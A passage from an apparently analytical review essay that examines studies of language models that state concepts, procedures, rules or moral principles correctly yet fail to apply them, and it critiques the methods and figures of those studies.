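Error rates differed widely by domain. Averaged over the seven models, the error rate for generation was about 71% in game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for biases. The game theory tasks were demanding. For example, a model might have to fill in a table of payoffs so that one player's best plan is to choose an action with probability 0.3, or so that a three-by-three game has a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which are outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Often every number in the table also had to be different. A person who understood these ideas perfectly would still sometimes make a mistake in the algebra.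 Some of the 71% is probably a failure to meet several conditions at once, and it seems harsh to call that a failure to understand the concept.

The overall figure for editing also mostly reflects game theory, which accounts for 630 of the 791 edits the researchers graded. The classification results are easier to interpret because each answer is a yes or no about one example. The models got about 21% of these answers wrong for game theory, 27% for literary techniques and 35% for biases.

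### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, such as believing that haikus follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or it may have no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. They then showed each model its own 320 answers, each in a separate query, and asked whether the answer was an example of the concept. The *incoherence score* is the share of answers on which the model contradicted itself, doubled so that random guessing scores 1.

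The average score was 0.22, so models contradicted about 11% of their own answers. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 contradicted over 30%, and in game theory Claude-3.5 scored 1.04, no better than chance. The researchers infer that models often have conflicting notions of the same concept.

That is one explanation, but a contradiction can also arise when a model can recognise a slant rhyme but writes a bad one, then correctly rejects it. GPT-4o's "soft" looks like this kind of mistake. For models as for people, recognising a rhyme is easier than writing a line that rhymes and makes sense. Such contradictions are still a problem for anyone who wants to use the poem, but they suggest that the model grasped the concept and failed to apply it.

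The researchers also designed an automated test that does not need human graders. It starts with a question from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake in it. The same model then grades the answers without being told which version it is seeing. Every grade that differs from the expected one counts as an error. In the table, both results appear as raw percentages, which are half of the published scores.

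| Model | Contradicts its own examples | Gives its own answers an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude-3.5 | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| Overall | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the overall 31% to 0.62 and call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that if a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. The test also misses any wrong answer that the model believed to be right and approved. The real number of misunderstandings must therefore be at least as high as the number of unexpected grades.

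This argument applies to the raw percentage, before doubling. If 31 of 100 grades are unexpected, and each involves a misunderstanding, then at least 31 of the 100 items involve one. The true number could be exactly 31, and 62 would then be twice the true number. Doubling the true number as well would keep the comparison fair, but the result can exceed 100, so it isn't a share of the items. The 0.62 figure is a reasonable way to correct for chance, but it isn't a lower bound on how often models misunderstand.

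Even 31% is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade involves a misunderstanding of the concept. The grader is instructed to accept an answer only if it is completely correct, including the reasoning, so it might reject a right answer because the explanation skips a step or because the question that the model wrote was ambiguous. A model may also fail to plant an error, for example by only rewording the answer, and then correctly approve it.

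It is hard to tell from an unexpected grade alone whether a model made its mistake in answering or in grading. In the researchers' own example, a Claude model wrote a question in which one person's father and another person's mother had grandfathers who were brothers, and answered that the two people are third cousins. It then graded this answer as wrong. The mistake was in the grading, since the brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren, the two people in the question, are third cousins.

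The results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 don't fit the claim that misuse comes from incoherence. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering. They almost never contradicted their own examples, but o3-mini gave unexpected grades to a third of its own answers and DeepSeek-R1 to a quarter. DeepSeek-R1 also got 23.5% of the classification questions wrong and failed more than half of the editing tasks. Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted their examples the most but had two of the three lowest rates of unexpected grades.

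One likely reason is that the tests differ in difficulty. A model that chooses its own examples can choose obvious ones and judge them consistently, yet still miss a subtle error in a full answer, which is much harder to spot. A model can also be consistently wrong, like someone who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern. Whatever the reason, a low incoherence score is not good evidence that a model uses a concept correctly.

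### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. This is the most serious gap in the study, because their framework uses definitions as keystones, which assumes that any person who can define one of these concepts can also use it. That is false of Newton's third law, which many students can recite but not use, and doubtful for some of the literary techniques. The 32 concepts include synesis, where words agree in meaning but not in grammar, and accismus, a pretended refusal of something one wants. A person who had memorised both definitions that morning might easily misjudge two or three examples out of ten.

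The researchers reply that the models made mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, and then could not name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (any length between 5 and 9 would work). Another model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. But the researchers selected these examples because they are odd, so we can't tell from them what share of the errors are like this. They could easily have given a few dozen students the definitions and the classification questions, and the results would have been much more informative.

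A related objection is that no teacher would take a single definition as proof of understanding without also seeing the student use the concept a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and simulated a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and *k* correct classifications. They counted a model as having understood the concept if it then classified ten more examples correctly. The average rate at which models met this standard rose from 0.19 when *k* was 0 to 0.40 when *k* was 4. They left out models that did no better than chance, and they describe the improvement as modest.

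It doesn't look so modest to me as a matter of arithmetic, since the figure doubles.

Ten correct answers out of ten is also a strict standard. A person who gets 91% of such questions right would meet it only about 39% of the time (0.91<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.39). If models got 27.5% of questions wrong regardless of the concept, they would meet it about 4% of the time (0.725<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.04), far less than 19%. So models probably handle some concepts well and others badly, and a few test cases help show which. A tester who can ask only five questions would do better to ask for one definition and four judgements than for five definitions.

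The Reddit posts are the weakest material in the benchmark. In one of them, a 19-year-old man worries that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Reasonable people could disagree about that, but the majority answer counted as correct even when the vote was two to one. There was also no guarantee that half of the correct answers were "yes". If most were "no", a model could beat 50% by always saying "no", and doubling the error rate would not correctly adjust for guessing.

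Claude-3.5's results suggest that the posts themselves caused some of the disagreement. The model wrote an example of each of the 11 biases and edited a post for each, and expert graders found no mistakes in either task. Yet its classifications differed from the psychologists' 31% of the time. A model that lacked the concepts could hardly have done so well on the other two tasks. Claude-3.5 may be bad at finding biases in long, messy stories, or the psychologists' labels may be unreliable.

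The problem remains even without the Reddit posts. The economics students' examples have definite answers, and the models still got about a fifth of them wrong, compared with half for random guessing. For models of that generation, then, a correct definition did not guarantee that a model understood the concept. The study reports results only for concepts that the models had defined correctly, so it does not show how much a correct definition improved the odds of applying the concept correctly.

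### Successor tests

All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models released in 2026. Researchers still cite the result in the present tense. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on whether models can stand in for human participants in experiments, describes potemkin understanding as something models "frequently" show. That may be true of current models, but the 2025 figures are not evidence of it.

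*CORE* (2025) gave models mathematics exercises and, whenever a model failed one, asked it to describe the concept the exercise was about. Most of the descriptions were accurate. GPT-4o, for instance, could restate the rational root theorem, which lists the possible fractional solutions of certain equations, after failing to use it properly. The failures were therefore usually not due to a missing definition, but this result does not show how often a model that knows a definition will fail. A model that can describe nearly every concept in the textbook will be able to describe nearly every concept it misuses, even if it misuses very few.

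Models may grasp definitions less well than the 94.2% suggests, because checking a definition is apparently harder for them than writing a standard one from memory. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged definitions instead of writing them. The researchers had expected the models to be very good at identifying correct definitions. The models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they had trouble recognising incomplete definitions and rejected some correct ones.

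*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest successor to the original study and has one researcher in common with it. It extended the test in which models judge their own examples, using 12 tests and 491 concepts drawn from general, medical and financial benchmarks. The ten models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are newer than those in the first study but now about a year old.

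Models still contradicted themselves. They later judged about 6% of the examples they had written as valid to be invalid, and about 17% of those they had written as invalid to be valid. The second figure was about 13% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 16% for GPT-5.2. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because the concepts were different and the instructions asked for examples that wouldn't be found in a textbook.

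In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then had to answer it. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, so the correction for chance uses *g* = 1/5. GPT-5.2's corrected score was 0.13, which means it chose "none of the above" about 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.13 ≈ 0.30). The test used few questions, and it is hard to tell whether the model answered badly or failed to rewrite the question properly, which might have left one of the original options correct.

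Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested whether consistent models are more reliable, using a collection of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. They measured how often each model repeated the mistakes associated with a concept, controlling for its performance on ordinary medical exam questions. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. In their statistical model, a 0.2 higher consistency score was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

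This agrees with the results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but two limitations weaken it as evidence. First, the pattern appears when the ten models are compared with each other, but not within each model. A model's consistency on a particular concept does not help predict whether it will make mistakes with that concept. Second, models that tend to approve whatever they are shown could score well on many of the consistency tests without understanding anything, as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge.

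The association also depends heavily on one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and must then recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. Models did this only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They often make a similar mistake in medicine, giving advice that is broadly right but leaving out when the patient should seek urgent help. But whether reasoning is complete depends partly on what the reader knows. The test's instructions give an example that asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reasoning is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Every number from 2 to 24 that isn't prime is divisible by 2 or 3, so a reader who knows this needs no further step, and a model could reasonably call the reasoning complete.

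## Applying a stated procedure or a written rule

People can reasonably disagree about whether a piece of reasoning is complete, but a procedure settles which of two decimals is larger. When a procedure or a text fixes the answer, a conflict of values can't explain a mistake, and readers can often see where the model went wrong. It may have misunderstood the rule, failed to recognise that it applied, or applied it incorrectly. Or it may have worked out the right answer without committing to it, for example by asking for more information.

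### Explaining how to compare decimals

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. The model answered that 9.11 is larger and that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21, when the difference is −0.79. GPT-4o made the same mistake and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models could explain that to compare decimals, you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used 9.90 and 9.11 as its example and ordered them correctly.

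Zhang argues that this is a permanent limit of *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models, when they are trained to predict text. Zhang gives three causes.

The first is how a model represents numbers. It turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang argues that the embedding of "9.11" is an average over all its uses, which include articles about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and software manuals as well as arithmetic. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". This is weak evidence about arithmetic, because Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits. It therefore has no single embedding for 9.11, and its later layers combine the digits according to context. A model may well continue "9.11 is a" with a date when it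 has no other context and still treat 9.11 as a number in a sum.

The second cause is the way a model computes. Zhang assigns the job of producing new values to the feed-forward layers, which compute functions made up of straight pieces. No such function is exactly equal to *x* × *y*, so Zhang concludes that models have to memorise results such as 43 × 78 = 3354. But a model doesn't need an exact function. It only needs to come close enough to pick the right whole number, over the range of numbers it meets. The argument also doesn't cover Zhang's own opening example, because comparing two numbers is much easier than multiplying them. The function

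max(0, *a* − *b*)

is made up of two straight pieces, and it is above zero exactly when *a* is greater than *b*.

Zhang adds, mistakenly, that multiplication lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve and that limits what a transformer can do without writing intermediate steps. Multiplication is a standard example of a problem inside TC<sup>0</sup>, so Zhang's argument doesn't prove that no model could learn to multiply without those steps, though this doesn't show that any model has.

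The third cause is that training to predict text never links instructions to their execution. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: as an explanation of the method, as an equation, and as a sentence giving the result. Inside Llama-2-7B, the explanations formed separate clusters from the equations and results. They probably would have done so however the model used them, because explanations look very different from equations. One cluster could also still influence the other. To find out whether a model uses the method it describes, researchers have to trace the calculation.

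Zhang has shown that certain models explained a method and then gave a wrong answer, but not that transformers must do this. Claude's correct worked example is evidence against that stronger claim. Claude evidently understood the method and could apply it to the same numbers, but didn't use it when the question seemed to need only a quick answer. This looks more like a failure to recognize that the method was needed than an inability to calculate.

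Writing out the steps also changes the theoretical limit. Zhang cites a proof by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues that a transformer that writes *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* components can. To multiply 742 by 89, for example, a model can write 742 × 9 = 6,678 and 742 × 80 = 59,360, and add them to get 66,038. Running code helps even more. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 15 discs this takes 2<sup>15</sup> − 1 = 32,767 moves. Zhang describes a test in which several models from 2025 did well when they were asked for a program that prints the moves rather than for the moves themselves.

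Zhang calls these methods workarounds and explicitly limits the analysis to models without tools or written reasoning, which now excludes much of ordinary use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats multi-step reasoning and writing and running code as standard abilities of models that act as agents. People also multiply three-digit numbers on paper, and we don't conclude from this that they don't understand multiplication. But Zhang points out that the model has to recognise when a question needs a workaround. If a model explains a method well and then gives an answer without any working, the user has little reason to assume that it used the method.

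### Calculating the best choice and making another

Claude showed little written working when it gave its wrong answer about decimals. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model follows a procedure right after writing out the calculation. The test was a *bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons that give random rewards. Each button has its own unknown average reward, and the player wants the highest total after 50 presses.

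A standard procedure, called *upper confidence bound* or UCB, gives each button a score that rises with its average reward so far and falls as the player learns more about it. In the researchers' worked examples the score is

score = average reward + √(1 / number of presses),

and an untried button counts as infinitely good. The player always presses the button with the highest score. Suppose that after three presses green scores 2.41, red 1.45 and blue −0.91, and the player has never pressed yellow or orange. The procedure requires one of the untried buttons. A greedy player presses green again.

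The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the procedure, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. But after a correct calculation, it made the greedy choice 58% of the time and chose the right button only 21% of the time, according to the paper's main text.

These two percentages are uncertain. The introduction gives 64% for greedy choices, not 58%. The caption to the results describes the 87% as the sum of a row in the table, which suggests that 58% and 21% are shares of all choices. If so, the shares after a correct calculation would be about 67% (58/87) and 24% (21/87). On any of these readings, the model acted on its own correct calculation no more than about a quarter of the time.

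The prompt named the procedure and the model calculated the scores correctly, so this wasn't a failure of grasp or recognition. The model failed at the last step, using the scores to choose a button. The failure also seems to be specific to untried buttons. When the models had to try every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as the procedure. Smaller Gemma2 models became less greedy after training that rewarded good choices, and a model that imitated the procedure's choices came close to its performance. These improvements suggest that the gap between knowing the procedure and following it isn't permanent.

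*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in small models that search scientific papers for answers. A model may correctly conclude that the answer is probably in a different section and then repeat the same search, or it may keep searching when it already has enough evidence. Training the models to draft a plan and then follow it made them more efficient without reducing their accuracy, but this could be because they drafted better plans rather than followed them more closely.

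All of these models are small or medium-sized, and Schmied and colleagues call for research on the leading ones. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), a newer study of agents in simple grid worlds, attributes some of the agents' failures to the way they turned information into action, not to a lack of information. But when the researchers inserted the beginning of an agent's reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's action followed the inserted reasoning. Written reasoning therefore does steer what these agents do, though not always correctly.

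### Laws, fees and numbered rules

Most written rules are less exact than UCB, and a reader often has to find the relevant rule before applying it. *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 legal tasks that Neel Guha and colleagues published in 2023, scores recalling a rule separately from reaching a conclusion under it. In some tasks, the model gets the rule for when a US federal court may hear a suit between citizens of different states, and must decide whether the court may hear a particular suit.

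GPT-4 scored much higher on the conclusion tasks than on the recall tasks, which is the opposite of defining a concept correctly and then misusing it. However, many of the conclusion tasks supply the rule, and some of the recall tasks are hard, such as naming the case that a passage should cite. The two sets of tasks also cover different rules, so the scores don't show how often a model that states a particular rule correctly will go on to apply it.

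*RuleArena*, which Ruiwen Zhou and colleagues published in late 2024, gives models long sets of real rules on airline baggage fees, US income tax and transfers of basketball players. The models of that time often failed to recognize a relevant rule even with the text in front of them, either missing it or confusing it with a similar one. They also made arithmetic errors after choosing the right rules, and a calculator would fix only those errors.

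In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) separate these causes much more cleanly. Most of the systems they tested are "System One" models, which choose from a list of options in a single pass without writing any text. For comparison, they included GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

The researchers' most informative experiment used 1,200 cases, each with a goal, a history of events and four numbered rules. The instructions were to apply the first rule whose condition held, or to take a default action if none did. The history contained enough information to determine whether each condition held, along with distracting facts that do not appear in the rules. The researchers asked each system about the facts and, separately, which of nine actions to take. They then asked for the action again, once with a list of the facts instead of the history, and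 once with the history followed by the system's own earlier answers about the facts.

The table shows how often four of the systems chose the right action.

| System | Facts alone | History alone | History and own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 100% | 79.1% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.4% | 79.7% | 95.5% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 100% | 55.1% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 92.8% | 93.1% |

The first column shows that these four systems applied the rules almost perfectly to a plain list of facts, which rules out a failure to understand the rules. Three of them did so without writing out any steps. This counts against any theory that such models cannot carry out a procedure, although this procedure was short, with only four rules.

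JEV, a commercial system, also answered almost every question about the facts correctly when working from the history, but it chose the wrong action in 251 cases. In 125 of them it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition was also true. In 103 it acted on a fact unrelated to the rules, and in the other 23 it used the default although a rule applied. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. When asked, JEV could say whether each condition held, but it often did not use that information to choose an action. Gick and Holyoak's participants similarly remembered the story about the general without using it.

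GPT-6.1's errors were different. In 62 of the 86, it applied a rule whose condition did not hold, usually because it had misread the history. Reminding it of its own answers hardly helped, because they contained the same misreadings. This supports the idea that a reasoning model that understands a rule will apply it, but the model can still apply the rule when it has the facts wrong.

Some systems had little trouble. Gemma-4-31B, which also answered without reasoning, chose correctly from the history 99.1% of the time. For systems that did have trouble, the best remedy was to ask the model only about the facts and let ordinary code apply the rules, which raised JEV to 99.6%. This works only if someone can write the rules as code, which nobody can do for a phrase like "financial interest".

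Li and colleagues also used airline and retail customer-service policies. In one test, they changed one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different action. JEV, Qwen3.8-27B and two other systems answered every question about the changed records correctly, but switched to another action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases. The best system, Eikos-27B, switched in 72%. By contrast, when told that the rules of a text-based cooking game differed from the usual ones, most of the systems followed the unusual rules at least 90% of the time. So they can follow a written rule that goes against habit, at least when told that the rule is unusual.

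GPT-6.1 did worse on the customer-service policies than several of the fast systems, mainly because it often didn't act when it should have. In 16.7% of the cases that called for an action, typically one the customer had just confirmed, it wrote back to the customer instead. In another 5.3%, it looked something up again. Together these make up 80% of its errors on the policies. They count as errors because the agents in the original successful conversations went ahead, but an airline might accept an extra confirmation before a model cancels a flight.

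### Noticing a problem without a hint

The customer-service tests put the policy in the prompt, but some rules are left unstated, such as the rule that you should check whether a question makes sense before you answer it. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) collects science questions that contain a fatal flaw and presents them to four models in different ways.

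In one question, Jake takes 561 club cards from a deck that started with 543, then returns 111. A model computed 543 − 561 + 111 = 93 when it was asked only for the answer. It was also asked whether the question had a problem, and it objected that Jake could not hold more cards than there were and that a standard deck has only 13 clubs.

Across 1,000 test questions, the models identified the flaw 75% to 95% of the time when asked whether there was one. When asked only to answer the question, they pointed it out 10% to 35% of the time. A mild hint, asking them to explain anything that prevented a valid answer, raised this to between 25% and 49%.

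The gap probably overstates what the models knew, because every test question is flawed, and a model that always replied "yes, there is a problem" would get a perfect score on detection. The researchers should have included some sound questions. The models are also old, the best known being GPT-4. Still, the difference is large. The rate without a hint divided by the rate with the direct question is about 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.11 for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with estimates of 0.57 and 0.22 for people in the two hint experiments with the general's story.

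### Cancer guidelines

Applying medical guidelines combines these difficulties, because a doctor has to find the right part of a long document, check the patient's details against it and then decide. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models, most of them released between December 2025 and April 2026. They used 1,586 questions based on American cancer guidelines and 419 based on published cases of colorectal cancer. The correct answer for each published case is what the patient's doctors did, which was often unusual, so only the guideline questions fairly test whether a model can apply a rule.

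The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got only 37.2% of the guideline questions right. For 35.7% of the questions, none of the nine models gave a correct answer. On 3.1% to 9.1% of all questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the answer was not graded "correct". Zhang and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-action gap. It includes answers that earned partial credit, so the model had not always chosen a different step.

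This gap explains only a small part of the poor results. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the largest gap, at 9.1%, but it fell short on about 68% of the guideline questions. If the gap was similar on the guideline questions alone, it accounts for about one in eight of those failures.

Recognizing which part of the guideline applies seems to have been a bigger problem. Some questions require the model to see that the patient now belongs in a different section, as when a patient with breast cancer develops brain metastases and should move to the section on those. The best score on these questions was 14.0%, and six of the nine models scored below 3%. When the model only had to choose among treatments within a section, seven models scored at least 40%. But the study didn't separately test whether the models could state the guideline, so some of these failures may have occurred because the models didn't know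 it.

The scoring program could also introduce errors, because it compares a recommended step with the official one partly by counting shared words. Two cancer specialists reviewed a sample and agreed with 93% of its results, though they saw each result before giving their own judgment. Two others checked the official answers to 80 questions that no model had answered correctly, and both judged only two of those answers to be wrong. Marking errors therefore probably don't fully explain the low scores.

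The knowledge-to-action gap consists largely of cases where the model did not commit to a treatment. Typically, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the correct one but asked for more information instead of choosing. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure to decide. But their paper describes the 920 questions about parallel treatments inconsistently, first as ones where the model must choose and later as ones where it must ask for more information before acting. If the second description is right, asking for more information was medically appropriate in some of these cases.

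A smaller gap is not a sign of better judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, 3.1%, because it committed to an answer more readily than the others, but it also had the lowest score on the guideline questions, 15.8%. On 20.9% of them, it went ahead when it should have stopped for more information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The seven more cautious models did so on 4.2% to 7.7% of the questions.

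## From moral principles to verdicts on cases

Specialists who write cancer guidelines try to specify the next step for every patient, but nobody has managed to do the same for morality. People who accept both "keep your promises" and "help those in danger" still have to decide what to do when they can't do both. So a model that endorses honesty and then advises someone to lie may have misapplied its principle, or it may have given more weight, perhaps rightly, to something else.

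### Why a mismatch is not always a mistake

The British philosopher W. D. Ross put such conflicts at the centre of his moral theory in 1930. He held that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, repaying kindness, helping others and not harming them. He called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each always counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by another. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should break the promise if that is the only way to prevent a serious accident. The promise still counts, so the person should make it up to the friend.

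Ross thought that anyone who reflected on these principles would see that they are true, but he offered no formula for ranking them. He also held that people can never be certain what they ought to do in a particular case. If he is right, a model that endorses "lying is wrong" should count lying as a reason against an act, but we can't infer its verdict on a particular case from the endorsement alone.

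Jonathan Dancy, another British philosopher, defends a more radical view called *particularism*. He argues that a fact that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is usually a reason to return it to them. But if the borrower discovers that the lender stole it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason at all to return it to the lender, rather than a reason that the library's claim outweighs. He concludes that good moral judgement can't depend on principles about what each kind of fact contributes.

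Suppose each fact about a case has a weight, which is positive if the fact favours the act and negative if it counts against it. Ross and Dancy both let the size of the weight vary from case to case, but only Dancy lets its sign vary.

Philosophers who defend principles, known as *generalists*, reply to Dancy that the relevant fact is the lender's right to the book, which always favours returning it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that a principle can include its own conditions, as in "return what you borrow, unless the lender had stolen it". Dancy doubts that anyone could finish the list of conditions. Brad Hooker objects to particularism on more practical grounds, arguing that it is hard to trust people to keep their promises if they won't accept that a promise always gives them a reason to keep it.

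The generalists have a good answer to the example of the stolen book, but it doesn't help a tester much, because the principles that people and models endorse are usually short and leave out most of the conditions. A mismatch between principle and verdict is therefore strong evidence of a mistake only if nothing in the case competes with the principle or makes an exception to it. A tester can also look for opposite verdicts on two descriptions of the same case, or for a verdict that changes with a fact that couldn't matter, since neither Ross nor Dancy would defend those.

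### Abstract values and particular wrongs

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, two tests that psychologists use on people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about abstract values, including one that asks how relevant "whether or not someone acted unfairly" is to right and wrong. The Moral Foundations Vignettes describe particular acts, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in a final exam, and ask how wrong each act is. Both tests group their items under values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each of the 68 vignettes is meant to involve only one of these values, so conflicts between values should rarely explain a mismatch between a model's answers on the two tests.

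The researchers ran each model 200 times, half of them with the questionnaire first, and kept 189 valid runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. Treating each run as a person, they measured how well the questionnaire scores predicted the vignette ratings, using *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that the scores account for. Depending on the moral value, *R*² was between 0.17 and 0.38 for people in an earlier study, between 0.01 and 0.06 for GPT-4, and between 0.04 and 0.10 for Claude. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.41 to 0.62 for people and at most 0.24 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for Claude. With five scores as predictors and samples of this size, chance would produce an *R*² of about 0.03, so the scores predicted almost none of the variation in the models' ratings.

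Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models are hypocrites because the values they profess don't match their judgements of particular acts, but the figures don't show this. People's scores vary because people have different values, but the runs all come from the same model and differ mainly because it chooses its words partly at random. A model that rated fairness as extremely relevant and cheating as extremely wrong in every run would be perfectly coherent, but there would be no variation for the questionnaire to predict. Claude came close to this on the questionnaire, giving the same answers to all 30 items in every valid run where the questionnaire came first.

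Comparing the levels of the ratings would have been more informative. Someone who says that fairness is highly relevant and then rates copying in an exam as "not at all wrong" has apparently contradicted themselves. Nunes and colleagues use a nearly identical example to explain what they mean by hypocrisy, but they base their case against the models on the correlations.

The two tests also probably don't measure the same thing. A person can think that loyalty matters a lot and still find a particular disloyal act only slightly wrong. Even among people, the questionnaire explains at most 38% of the variation in the ratings. To use these tests fairly, researchers would need to compare many models with each other, as psychologists compare many people.

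### Rewording a dilemma

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between a model's answers to different questions about the same dilemma. They wrote four dilemmas. In one, your dying mother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is, and you tell her he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. For each dilemma they wrote three questions in the spirit of deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; three in the spirit of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare; and three in the spirit of virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do.

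They put the resulting 36 questions to three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical formulas, and the researchers compared pairs of answers within the same dilemma and ethical school. The highest contradiction rate they report is 78%, or seven pairs out of nine, for the deontological questions about the dementia dilemma. Over the whole study, their tables imply 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

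The three questions in each set were supposed to differ only in phrasing, but some are about opposite acts. One question about the mother includes the objection that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another includes the objection that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Each objection is followed by "Is this morally correct?" Someone who thinks the lie is right should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

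Other questions change the facts. In one utilitarian question about a library funding dilemma, money for small rural branches would do more good than extra convenience for city dwellers. In another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A utilitarian ought to answer these differently. The questions also never name the moral school they are meant to represent, so the models had not adopted a theory that they could fail to apply.

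The standard for a contradiction was loose as well. Llama concluded in one answer about the mother that whether the choice is morally correct (*M*) depends on motives and consequences (*B*). In another, it concluded that this depends on weighing honesty against protecting her (*W*) and considering the long-term effects (*E*). The researchers translated these conclusions as

*M* ↔ *B* and *M* ↔ O(*W* ∧ *E*),

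where ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and O means "it is obligatory that". Together the formulas imply that *B* ↔ O(*W* ∧ *E*). The researchers treated this as a conflict because the two sides mean different things. But two statements with different meanings can both be true, and nothing in these formulas prevents it. Most readers would say that Llama gave much the same answer twice, namely that it depends.

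Some of the 19 pairs may be real contradictions, but this study is only weak evidence that even small models often contradict themselves. It did not test any leading models.

### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

A model can also reach the expected verdict without relying on the expected principle. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge the same 500 short cases. For many of the cases, the people and models also chose the principles behind their verdicts from a list of ten, including harm, honesty, gratitude and keeping promises. The researchers adapted the list from a later version of Ross's theory.

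Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human judges' majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. The human judges agreed with each other about 88% of the time. Agreement about principles was much lower. It was measured as overlap, which is the number of principles that both judges chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one judge picks harm and gratitude and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.69 between two of the leading models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model.

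Machidon and colleagues emphasise that models cite different moral grounds from people even when the verdicts match. But people differed from each other nearly as much, and the 0.35 figure includes several small models. I find it more striking that people who agreed on the verdict so often disagreed about the reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. An evaluator testing for competence can't simply check a model's reasons against one person's.

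### Noticing what matters

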